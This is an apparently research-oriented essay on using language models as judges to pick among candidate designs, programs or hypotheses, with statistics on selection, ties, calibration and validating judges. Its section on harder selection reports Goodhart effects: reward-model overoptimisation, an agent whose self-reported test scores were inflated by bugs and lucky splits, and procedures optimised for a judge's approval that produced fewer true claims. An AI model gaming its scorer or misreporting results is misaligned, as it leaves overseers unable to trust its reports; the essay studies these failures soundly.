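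Suppose that ratings and outcomes follow a joint bell curve with correlation *r*, and put both on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Candidates with a rating of *s* then have an average outcome of *r* × *s*. Let $e_N$ be the average value of the highest of *N* random draws from a bell curve, which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.74 for 15. The top-rated of *N* candidates has an average rating of $e_N$, so its average outcome is $r\,e_N$. Someone who knew every outcome in advance would get $e_N$, and a random choice would get 0. Recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge achieves, is therefore

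$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's pick} - \text{random pick}}{\text{best pick} - \text{random pick}} = \frac{r\,e_N - 0}{e_N - 0} = r$$

The table applies this rule to candidates whose results have a standard deviation of four percentage points, like the fitness of the Genesys designs. It gives the average gain over a random choice, in percentage points.

| Candidates to choose from | Perfect choice | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.04 |
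|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with outcomes accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in them, but it achieves 30 per cent of the possible gain. Choosing from 100 candidates, it gains more than a perfect judge choosing between two, so a weak judge can be worth using when candidates are easy to write but hard to test. The R² of 0.49 that Claude Opus 5.5 reached in the Kaggle forecasts corresponds to a correlation of 0.7, which would achieve 70 per cent of the possible gain. At a correlation of 0.04, however, choosing from even 100 candidates gains almost nothing.

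The correlation has to be measured on the kind of candidates the laboratory will choose from. It also has to hold at the top of the scale, because the laboratory will choose only the top-rated candidate. Scores like those at the 2014 NeurIPS conference, which barely correlated with citations among accepted papers, would be nearly useless for finding the best candidate.

Noise can harm selection more when it is larger for some candidates than for others. Imagine two conventional designs that both reach 52 per cent accuracy and two unusual ones that both reach 50. The judge's scores are reliable for the conventional designs, which both get 5, but noisy for the unusual ones, which get 2 and 6. The correlation between score and accuracy is 0.33, yet the top-rated design is one of the two worst, so recovery is −100 per cent. The larger a judge's errors are for some type of candidate, the more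 often that type will be ranked first by mistake.

Ties also break the rule, because a judge that gives several candidates the same top score leaves the choice to chance. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives the example of four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the average quality of the pick is 0.74. In a simulation with a fixed amount of noise, recovery was 57.6 per cent with a continuous scale, 54.9 per cent with 20 possible scores and 40.8 per cent with five.

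### Overall correlation and correlation within a group

Landesberg's main study, from March 2026, covers 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt has four answers from two sizes of Llama model, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The standard of quality was a reference score from 0 to 1 that came with the dataset. That score is itself a proxy, so the study tests selection against a reference opinion rather than a measured outcome.

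Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference. The recovery was 21.0 per cent (95 per cent interval 18.9 to 23.3), less than half the 47 per cent one might expect from the selection rule. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6 per cent of the time, not much more often than the 25 per cent a random choice would give.

The overall correlation is misleading because it mixes two abilities. A judge may recognise that some prompts get better answers than others, or it may recognise which answer to a given prompt is best. Only the latter helps with choosing an answer. In this invented example, the judge has the first ability and entirely lacks the other:

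| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt: rating | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Easy prompt: quality | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Hard prompt: rating | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Hard prompt: quality | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Across all eight answers, the correlation is 0.96, but within each prompt it is zero. Choosing between the two top-rated answers gives the same average quality as choosing at random.

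A formula separates the two parts. Let $b_S$ and $b_O$ be the shares of the variation in ratings and in reference scores that come from differences between prompts. Then

$$r_{\text{overall}} = \sqrt{b_S\, b_O}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-b_S)(1-b_O)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts made up 74 per cent of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81 per cent of the variation in the reference. In the overall correlation of 0.47, the correlation between prompts therefore has a weight of 0.77 and the correlation within prompts only 0.22. The correlation within prompts was 0.27, so it contributed 0.06 of the 0.47.

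A within-prompt correlation of 0.27 would still imply a recovery of 27 per cent. Landesberg attributes the remaining shortfall mainly to ties, and suggests that uneven noise and unusually extreme values may also contribute. Although the scale had 101 possible scores, GPT-5 used only about 20 and gave similar answers the same score. As a result, 67 per cent of pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied, compared with 16 per cent in the reference.

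Research proposals have the same problem. If a judge's correlation is calculated across proposals for many projects, it may mostly reflect which projects are promising, and that won't help a laboratory choose among proposals for one project. Genesys avoided this problem because all its designs had the same purpose.

Including obviously bad candidates also makes a judge look better. Each of Landesberg's prompts had a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 per cent, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart.

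#### How well the rule holds

Landesberg also ran five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall *r* | Within-prompt *r* | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For all five, recovery was within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, whereas the overall correlation exceeded recovery by 11 to 23 points. The rule also held for 512 maths problems with answers marked right or wrong, where the within-problem correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 32 per cent.

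The rule worked less well on two other collections of answers. On RewardBench 2, which has four answers per prompt, the correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 87 per cent. On HelpSteer2, which has two, the correlation was similar, at 0.62, but recovery was only 50 per cent. So the rule gives a reasonable first estimate, but calculating recovery directly is better when the data are available.

#### Comparing answers in pairs

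Asking GPT-5 to compare similar answers directly should help if it can tell them apart but gives them the same score. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs. Direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent and raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5 had scored both answers equally although the reference favoured one. When it compared these answers directly, it agreed with the reference 78.5 per cent of the time, so it could evidently distinguish many answers that it had scored equally.

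These recovery figures apply to choices between two answers, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier. It is unsettled whether pairwise judging helps with more than two candidates, because tests with four gave mixed results. In an exploratory analysis of 3,741 prompts, combining the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7 to 51.3 per cent, but hardly any prompts had all six possible comparisons. In a stricter test with all six, comparison did worse than separate scores and used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that models process). Recovery fell from 26.2 to 12.3 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8 to 68.6 per cent for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Those 40 prompts can't be typical, because GPT-5's 79.8 per cent is far above its 21.0 per cent in the main study.

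### Choosing which of 15 programs to run

Foster and colleagues, at Meta, tested a judge's selections in a setting where they affect measured results. They used AIRA-dojo, an agent that solves machine-learning tasks by writing a program, running it, and then repeatedly modifying the best program so far. Normally it writes one modification and runs it. In the new version, it writes 15, a judge compares them in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. The judge receives each program's code and the plan behind it, along with earlier programs and their scores. The same open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote and judged the programs, so any improvement came from the selection, not from a stronger model.

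The researchers also tested a judge that could run small pilot experiments first, for example by training on part of the data. The pilots had about five minutes of processor time, which counted toward the agent's 24 hours. The model tended to stop too early, so the researchers told it that it had 45 minutes.

Each version attempted 20 tasks ten times. A score of 0 is the worst result any agent had achieved on a task, and 1 is the best published result when the benchmark came out. For comparison, the researchers ran all 15 programs at every step and kept the one with the best validation score (its score on data held back from training). They did not count the extra computing time.

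| How the agent chose among 15 programs | Average score | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 0% |
| Judge reads the programs | 0.711 | 42% |
| Judge also runs pilot experiments | 0.729 | 70% |
| Best validation score after running all 15 | 0.748 | 100% |

The last column shows each gain over random choice as a share of the gain from running everything. For the judge that only reads, this is (0.711 − 0.684) / (0.748 − 0.684) = 42 per cent. This share is similar to recovery but not identical, because each choice affects which programs the agent writes next. If the agent could choose by the hidden test scores, it would reach 0.759, and as shares of that larger gain the figures would be 36 and 60 per cent.

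The gains are barely statistically significant. A random run with the reading judge beat a random run without it on the same task about 59 per cent of the time, with the lower end of the 95 per cent interval at 50.7 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The judge with pilots also won about 59 per cent of the time, with a lower end of 50.2 per cent, so its lead in average score over the reading judge may be partly luck.

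Either judge would have saved more than eight hours. The agent with the reading judge needed 14.9 hours to reach the score that the unguided agent reached in 24, and the agent with pilots needed 15.5. The pilots slowed progress at first, and their advantage appeared later in the run. Subtracting the time the reading judge itself needed lowers the final score only from 0.711 to 0.708.

#### Why modest accuracy was enough

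In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs, GPT-5 picked the more promising program 64.7 per cent of the time by reading alone, 78.5 per cent with five minutes of pilot experiments, and 84.0 per cent with four hours. The formula that converts pairwise accuracy to a correlation gives 0.44 for reading alone and 0.78 for five minutes of experiments. From these correlations, the selection rule predicts recoveries of 44 and 78 per cent, close to the 42 and 70 per cent in the full runs. The match is partly luck, since the test used a different model and different tasks and left out near-ties.

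A judge that is right 65 per cent of the time will usually fail to pick the best program. If it were that accurate in every round, the best of 15 programs would get through all four rounds of the tournament about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent by chance. But the program that beats it will usually be above average too, which is enough for the search to progress.

The judge's mistakes also do little harm in this system. The agent runs whichever program the judge picks, so an overrated program uses up one run and gets a measured score, and the agent then modifies the program with the best measured score. In Genesys, by contrast, a proposal that never passed review got no measured score.

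Runs that made better choices tended to have better final results. Foster and colleagues calculated how much the chosen programs outscored the average of the 15, and this margin had a correlation of 0.55 with each run's final score. The calculation pools runs with no judge, with a reading judge and with pilots, so some of the correlation comes from differences between the three methods. The correlation among runs with the same judge could be lower.

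### Judges that state how unsure they are

A judge that predicts a range of possible results is more useful in a search than one that predicts a single number. Suppose a laboratory already has a program that runs 1.5 times as fast as the original. A judge predicts with certainty that candidate A will also be 1.5 times as fast. It gives candidate B an 80 per cent chance of being only as fast as the original and a 20 per cent chance of being three times as fast. B's expected speed is lower, at 1.4 times the original, but only B could improve on the laboratory's existing program, with a one-in-five chance of doubling its speed.

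Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, applied forecasts of this kind to GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out the basic calculations of machine learning on graphics processors. Developers increasingly have language models write thousands of versions of a kernel, and compiling and timing each one can take much longer than writing it. In this study, published in May 2026, a language model read a reference kernel and a new version and spread its probability over eight ranges of relative speed. Its expected speed-up is

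$$\hat{S} = \sum_{b=1}^{8} p_b\, m_b$$

where $p_b$ is the probability of range *b* and $m_b$ is a typical speed-up within it.

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, ranked 480 kernels for six tasks. The fastest kernel in its top 5 per cent reached 77 per cent of the best available speed-up, and the fastest in its top half reached 94 per cent. A random selection of kernels would also score well above zero, so these percentages are not recoveries in the sense used above. The model was least accurate on the fastest kernels, where accuracy matters most, and underestimated the speed of those that were more than four times as fast as the reference.

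The model's forecasts were more accurate when it was more confident. Its most confident forecasts were off by less than 0.5 times the reference speed on average, and its least confident ones by more than 2 times. Training the model only to name the right range weakened this relation, and adding a penalty for misplaced probability strengthened it.

Khan and colleagues propose that a search should rely on confident forecasts and measure the kernels whose forecasts are uncertain. Their live experiment tested a simpler method, in which confidence played no separate role in deciding what to measure. The search wrote four times as many kernels as usual and measured only the quarter with the highest expected speed-up. With the same number of measurements as an ordinary search, it found a faster kernel on three of the six tasks and an equally fast one on another. The ordinary search did better on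 the other two, by 5 and 7 per cent, apparently because it had found nearly the best kernel within the first few steps.

Landesberg tested the idea of checking where the judge is unsure, though on chatbot answers. The judge gave a range for each score, and Landesberg looked up reference scores for the quarter of prompts with the widest ranges. This captured 26 per cent of the advantage that an ideal choice of prompts would have over a random one. Looking up the prompts where the top two scores were closest captured only 5 per cent, because the top scores were nearly always tied.

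### What happens when a search selects harder

The selection rule applies to a single choice, but many systems choose repeatedly or train on the judge's scores. In those systems, *r* is a less reliable guide because selecting for high ratings favours both high-quality candidates and candidates the judge has mistakenly overrated.

Suppose ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with quality. One can write each rating as quality plus an independent error, where quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has three times as much variance. The top-rated of ten candidates then has a rating 3.1 points above average, of which 0.8 is quality and 2.3 is error. The top-rated of 1,000 has a rating 6.5 points above average, of which 1.6 is quality and 4.9 is error. Choosing from more candidates still finds a better one, but it roughly doubles the gap between the chosen candidate's rating and its quality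 as measured in the laboratory.

This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists the four forms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished. The one just described is the regressional form. In the extremal form, a relation that holds for ordinary candidates no longer holds for extreme ones. In the causal form, raising the measure doesn't raise the goal because the two were only correlated. In the adversarial form, someone games the measure.

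Whether harder selection eventually does harm depends on how extreme the errors can get. For certain families of distributions, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows that selection stays useful if very high quality is more common than very large errors. As large errors become relatively more common, harder selection first stops helping and then makes the result worse. For example, if one candidate in 100 is worthless but gets a perfect rating because of a bug in the judge, the chance of at least one such candidate is about 10 per cent among ten candidates and 63 per cent among 100. Among 1,000 it is practically certain, so a laboratory that picks the top-rated candidate from that many will almost certainly pick a worthless one.

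In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to *Qualixar OS* (2026), they found that continued training kept raising the reward model's scores but eventually worsened true performance.

#### Selecting on lucky measurements

Real test results have errors too, and a search can select for those in the same way. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an agent trying to improve a small model's ability to follow instructions. The original model scored 47.3 per cent on the full test of 541 prompts. One of the agent's versions scored 52 per cent on a sample of 50 prompts, but the standard error was 7 points, and the full test showed no improvement. If an agent tries 15 equally good versions on such a sample, the best will on average appear about 12 points (1.74 standard errors) better than it is. On the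 full test, where the standard error is 2.1 points, the exaggeration is under 4 points.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects a long search. They scored their agent by the percentage of human entrants it beat in 30 past Kaggle competitions. In one version, the agent tested its own programs, often on different splits of the data, and reported the results. In the other, a separate program tested all of the agent's programs on the same hidden data.

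| Who tested the programs | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| A separate program, on fixed hidden data | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With self-reported scores, two more days of searching brought no improvement. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this to lucky data splits and to bugs, including one that produced perfect scores whatever the program did and stopped further progress. They found little sign that the agent had overfitted to its test data, because choosing the final program by the hidden scores used in the search worked about as well as choosing it by data the search had never used. But the fixed test changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Foster and colleagues adopted the same kind of test for their runs.

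#### Optimising for a judge

When an AI judge's ratings guide the whole search, there may be no measured score to reveal its errors. *Recipes for Creativity* (Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand, 2026) adapted FunSearch, an evolutionary method from mathematics, to invent recipes for a baking contest. A language model rated each recipe on qualities such as taste and crowd appeal, and the highest-rated recipes served as examples for the next round. Four language models then scored the final recipes for creativity from 1 to 5.

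Repeated search raised the in-loop judge's average score from 4.00 to 4.71, but the final creativity score stayed at about 4.1. More rounds didn't raise creativity either. It averaged 3.92 after 5 iterations, 3.84 after 15 and 3.93 after 30. The in-loop judge was mostly rating qualities other than creativity, so these results are weaker evidence against it than they seem.

The choice of judge made more difference than the number of rounds. Recipes selected by a smaller model scored 0.16 points higher than those selected by a larger one. The larger model was also one of the four final scorers, so one would expect its selections to score higher, if anything. But the effect is small, and the choice of judge and the recipe writer's randomness setting together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. Nobody cooked the recipes, so the study shows how one judge's selections score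 with other judges, but not whether people would like the food.

*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* provides the clearest measurement for ideas, because its benchmarks record the result of every possible experiment. Models proposed claims such as "this change to a network helps more when that other part is present", and a program checked each one. The researchers then had Claude Opus rewrite the procedure for proposing claims over three rounds, and kept the changes that raised a judge's combined score for novelty and quality. They developed the procedure with Claude Sonnet on the neural-network benchmark, NAS-Bench-201, and applied it unchanged to other models and to the training-settings benchmark, HPOBench.

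| Benchmark and proposing model | True claims before | True claims after | Judge's score before (2–20) | Judge's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, Claude Opus | 87% | 28% | 8.25 | 8.88 |
| Networks, GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 26% | 8.04 | 8.63 |
| Training settings, Claude Sonnet | 82% | 43% | 8.12 | 9.17 |
| Training settings, Claude Opus | 90% | 42% | 8.17 | 9.96 |
| Training settings, GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 35% | 8.33 | 8.63 |

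The judge's score rose in every case, while the share of true claims fell by about half or more. The rewritten instructions banned two kinds of claim because experts would find them obvious, but these kinds were the most often true. On the network benchmark, 28 per cent of all possible claims of one kind and 17 per cent of the other are true, compared with 7 per cent of the rest. On the training-settings benchmark, the new claims were also less often true than ordinary claims of the same kind, so the ban can't explain all of the drop there.

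Before any rewriting, the judge's quality ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the number of true claims in a set, so the judge would have looked useful in a one-off comparison. Three rounds of optimisation then raised the judge's ratings but made the claims less true. This result comes from one run of one procedure, and other runs might have turned out differently.

The researchers also evolved procedures by scoring them on whether their claims proved true when checked, giving credit for true claims that other models had thought unlikely. One such procedure drafts 30 claims and keeps ten. In 24 new runs with Claude Sonnet on the network benchmark, 83 per cent of its claims were true, compared with 79 per cent of claims proposed directly. The researchers had picked this procedure from 19 evaluations before confirming it, and they later found a flaw in the score used to evolve it. Even with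 that flaw, selecting for measured truth did not lead to the collapse that came from selecting for a judge's approval.

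## How to test a judge that stands in for a costly measurement

In the hypothesis study, the researchers could see the judge's ratings become misleading only because their benchmarks already contained every result. A laboratory with new proposals has no such record, so it has to make some measurements that it would otherwise skip. How much it learns from them depends largely on decisions it makes before the first measurement.

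### Before the first run

The laboratory should first decide what it will use the rating for, because different uses need different tests. A judge that discards bad proposals has to tell them from acceptable ones, but it doesn't need to rank the acceptable ones. A judge that picks one proposal out of 15 has to identify the best one. The laboratory should test a novelty filter by the share of repeats it catches, not by comparing its ratings with fitness.

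The next step is to define the outcome by choosing the benchmarks, the model size, the amount of training, and how to treat candidates that fail. Genesys compared designs that had been tested at different numbers of model sizes, and gave failed designs no score. A laboratory could instead compare all designs at the smallest size and either give failed designs the score of random guessing or report them separately. Either rule is defensible if the laboratory chooses it before seeing any results.

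Some candidates should run twice, so that the laboratory learns how noisy the outcome is. If *m* candidates each run twice, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two results for candidate *i*, the variance of the noise is approximately

$$\sigma^2_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^2$$

Suppose fitness has a standard deviation of 0.04 across designs, as in Genesys, and two runs of the same design typically differ by 0.04. The noise then has a variance of 0.0008, half of the total variance of 0.0016, so the reliability of fitness is 0.5. With 20 pairs of runs, the 95 per cent interval for that estimate would be about 0 to 0.7. With 100 pairs, it would be about 0.3 to 0.6. Repeating only the training also misses the differences between programmers' versions of the same idea. To include those, the system has to write the code again.

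Finally, the judge has to give its ratings before any results exist, and the laboratory should store them with the prompt and the exact model version. Otherwise the judge's memory of earlier experiments could include the results, or the researchers could adjust the prompt until the ratings fit. Adjusting the prompt is fine as long as the final test uses new candidates.

### Running some of the rejected proposals

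To find out whether a filter works, the laboratory has to run a random sample of the proposals the filter rejected. If it runs only the rejected proposals that look most promising, it learns nothing reliable about the others.

In an invented example, a judge rates 200 proposals and accepts 120. The laboratory runs all 120, along with 20 of the 80 rejected ones. Each of those 20 represents four rejected proposals, so it counts four times in any estimate for the whole set. The laboratory considers a fitness above 0.65 good.

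| | Proposals | Runs | Mean fitness | Good designs among the runs | Estimated good designs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 120 | 120 | 0.612 | 20 | 20 |
| Rejected | 80 | 20 | 0.600 | 2 | 8 |

The accepted proposals did better by 0.012 on average. If fitness has a standard deviation of 0.04 in both groups, the standard error of this difference is

$$0.04 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{120} + \frac{1}{20}} = 0.0097$$

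The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from −0.007 to 0.031. The filter may have raised average fitness by about three percentage points, or lowered it slightly. The second fraction has to be 1/20, because counting a run four times adds no information. Software that treated the weighted data as 80 separate runs would give an interval from 0.001 to 0.023, and the laboratory would wrongly conclude that the filter works.

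The weights don't affect the difference in means, but they do change the estimated share of good designs that the filter kept. The filter appears to have kept 20 out of 22 (91 per cent) without the weights, but 20 out of an estimated 28 (71 per cent) with them. Accepting 120 proposals at random would have kept 60 per cent. The 71 per cent estimate is also very uncertain because it depends on two good designs among 20 runs. The true share could be between about 45 and 90 per cent.

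A study needs far more runs to detect a difference as small as 0.012. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, each group needs about

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{0.04}{0.012}\right)^2 \approx 175$$

In the example, 120 and 20 runs give that chance only if the difference is at least 0.027. Running all 80 rejected proposals would lower this minimum to 0.016.

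Genesys already had 1,062 measured designs, so about 95 rejected proposals would have been enough to detect a difference of 0.012, assuming the same standard deviation at the smallest size. The code for them would have cost about $2,100 ($22.54 each), which is about 6 per cent of what Cheng and colleagues spent on language models to design the 1,162 architectures. The training runs would have taken about 11 hours on the machine they describe.

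The laboratory can also run more of the proposals that just missed the pass mark, because a small change in the mark would affect them most. It then weights each result by the inverse of the proposal's chance of selection, so a proposal with a one-in-two chance counts twice and one with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times.

### Comparing the judge with simpler rules

When the results are in, the laboratory should analyse each judge and each task separately before averaging, since pooling can hide a real relation or create a false one. It should then check whether simple rules predict the results as well as the judge does. These rules could use the proposal's length, the cost of writing it or its similarity to designs that have already succeeded. Similarity can be a strong baseline, as the nearest-neighbour method was in the forecasting study by Wang and colleagues.

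Length and formatting alone can help predict which of two answers is preferred. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple programs on surface features of the text in four public collections for testing judges. The programs picked the preferred answer in 55 to 67 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. The designers of one collection, RewardBench, had tried to remove the advantage of longer answers, and as a result the shorter answer was the preferred one in 59.7 per cent of pairs. A judge that scored 60 per cent on RewardBench would have shown no more skill than a rule that always picks the shorter answer.

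The laboratory should test the judge and the simple rule on the same candidates and report an interval for the difference in their performance. It can calculate the interval with the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the difference each time. If some designs are closely related, the program should draw whole families instead of individual designs.

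The main metric should match the decision the judge is used for. For a judge that filters proposals, it could be the share of good proposals kept and the computing time saved. For a judge that picks one candidate, it is recovery.

### Turning ratings into expected results

A laboratory may also want to know what result to expect from a rating of 4. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe a way to estimate this from a small number of measured cases. They designed it for comparing the average quality of systems that write answers, such as chatbots. In its recommended form, it has five steps:

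1. The judge scores every answer from every system.
2. The researchers measure the quality of a random sample of answers from one system.
3. They use this sample to fit a curve that converts scores into expected quality.
4. They average the converted scores for each system, correct the average for errors found in measured answers, and calculate an interval.
5. They measure 50 to 200 answers from each of the other systems to check whether the curve is right on average there too. If it isn't, they fit a new curve for that system or decline to state its average quality.

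The curve comes from isotonic regression, which finds the best fit that never goes down as the score goes up. Suppose equal numbers of designs are rated 3, 4 and 5, and their average accuracies are 50, 53 and 51 per cent. Isotonic regression predicts 50 per cent for a rating of 3 and 52 per cent for ratings of 4 and 5. A version that also uses answer length ranked the systems more accurately, because judges often give long answers higher scores regardless of their quality.

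The corrected average in step 4 is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(S_i) + \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L}\left(Y_i - f^{(-i)}(S_i)\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is the judge's score, $Y_i$ the measured quality, $f$ the curve and $L$ the set of measured answers. The curve $f^{(-i)}$ is fitted without answer *i*, so that an answer's own measurement doesn't affect its prediction. If the converted scores average 51.5 and the measured answers average 0.4 below their predictions, the estimate is 51.1. Landesberg and Narayan compute the interval with a bootstrap that refits the curve to each resample, because a curve fitted to few measurements is uncertain.

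#### How well the method worked

The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with answers from five systems built on Llama models. One of the five gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, served as the measured quality. The test therefore shows how well the method predicts a more expensive model's scores, which are a much easier target than the result of an experiment.

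The method put 99 per cent of the pairs of systems in the right order when 5 per cent of one system's answers, or about 250, were measured. Averaged over all the sample sizes tested, it ordered 94 per cent of pairs correctly, a small gain over the 91 per cent for the raw scores.

The intervals improved far more. In 50 repetitions, nominal 95 per cent intervals calculated from the raw scores never contained the true value, while the method's intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time. The raw scores were consistently off, so averaging thousands of them gives a narrow interval around the wrong value, and collecting more would only make it narrower.

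Landesberg and Narayan put the total cost at $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score everything, so their method is about 14 times cheaper. Their total leaves out the checks in step 5. At the same prices, measuring 50 to 200 answers from each of the other four systems would make the method 9 to 12 times cheaper instead.

The unhelpful system failed the check because the curve overestimated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other three systems passed. The curve may have been wrong because the first system gave few answers as bad as the unhelpful system's, which left little data at the lowest scores. In a separate experiment with programs and automatic tests, GPT-4o mini also failed the check because it overestimated the quality of its own programs by 0.065. Discovery systems in which one model both writes and judges the candidates could have the same problem.

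#### What the method assumes

The measured answers have to be a random sample, and the measured quality has to be what the laboratory cares about. The curve also has to be right on average for each new system, both at the start and over time. The check tests only this average, so it can miss a judge that overrates one kind of answer and underrates another by the same amount.

Calibrating on an unrepresentative sample can cause large errors. In an experiment with pairs of answers, Landesberg and Narayan fitted the curve to data in which the first answer won 30 per cent of the time, then applied it to data in which the first answer won about 51 per cent of the time. The estimate was 0.14 too low. Similarly, a laboratory that fitted its curve only to accepted proposals could overestimate the rejected ones.

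Passing the check is also weak evidence if few cases were measured. If designs scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.04, a check on 50 runs would reliably detect only an average error of 0.016 or more. With 200 runs, it would reliably detect an average error of 0.008 or more.

Calibration doesn't make a judge better at choosing between candidates, because a curve that never decreases can't reverse their order. For the Genesys reviewers, the curve would be almost flat, predicting a fitness of about 0.61 for nearly every accepted design. It would at least keep people from assuming that a design rated 4.5 will perform better.

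### Why ratings alone are not enough

Because measurements are expensive, people may want to assess a judge from its ratings alone. Psychologists evaluate tests with statistics that don't require the correct answers, and Zhu examined what one can learn about a judge from them. Claude Haiku 4.5 read short answers to science questions and decided which of ten statements each one contained. Zhu had built the answers from these statements and therefore knew every correct verdict.

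One of the statistics, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it. With *K* items, it is

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers that get a "yes" on item *j* and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. Anyone who took 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have given the same mediocre mark to a judge that made no mistakes.

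The near-match is partly a coincidence. If the judge's errors had been independent of one another, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. The interval around the difference between the two coefficients runs from about −0.07 to 0.07. But the problem is general, because the formula doesn't depend on whether a verdict is correct. A judge that reversed every correct verdict would get the same KR-20 as the correct verdicts, since swapping "yes" and "no" changes neither $p_j(1-p_j)$ nor $s^2$.

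Checking the judge against the correct verdicts was far more informative. The judge accepted 10.4 per cent of the statements that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1 per cent of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so someone using this judge would know which items to rewrite.

Asking the same judge several times doesn't replace measurement either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took majority votes from repeated judgments by the same model. Five votes from Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model they tested, raised accuracy on a difficult set of paired answers only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. The votes shared most of their errors, with a correlation above 0.94 for the Qwen3 models, so a near-unanimous verdict was often wrong.

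#### Changing the substance and watching the rating

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested something closer to validity without running any experiments. They made two kinds of small edit to scientific claims. Some edits changed only the form, such as the order of the clauses. Others made the claim go further than its evidence, for example by extending a claim about a method's performance in one river basin to all basins, or by removing a "may". Three people labelled the edits independently, and the test included only edits whose effect a majority confirmed.

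A good judge of whether claims overreach should keep its verdict after an edit to form and change it after an edit to substance. The researchers asked seven judges for graded scores and chose each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict for at least 90 per cent of the edits to form. On average, the judges kept their verdict for 94.5 per cent of these edits, but changed it for only 31.9 per cent of the edits to substance. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict for 56.1 per cent of the edits to substance, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, for 9.3 per cent.

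The judges' verdicts changed more often when a claim was broadened to cover more cases (38.3 per cent) than when it was made to sound more certain (26.2 per cent). Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21 per cent of the time. A coarse scale may explain some of the misses, since a judge can detect a difference without changing its score. Most of the seven judges were small, inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better.

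A laboratory could adapt this test to proposals by taking a design that trained successfully, removing the component that keeps training stable, and asking the judge to rate both versions. If the ratings are the same, the judge is unlikely to predict outcomes that depend on that component. If the flawed version gets a lower rating, the judge has detected one known problem, but it may still fail to predict which of two sound designs will perform better.

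### When the proposals come from a new generator

Medical researchers have long had the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters to patients. A trial of a heart drug might measure cholesterol because waiting for heart attacks would take years. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that a correlation between the surrogate and the true outcome is not enough. Finding that a treatment has no effect on the surrogate should also be valid evidence that it has no effect on the true outcome, and vice versa.

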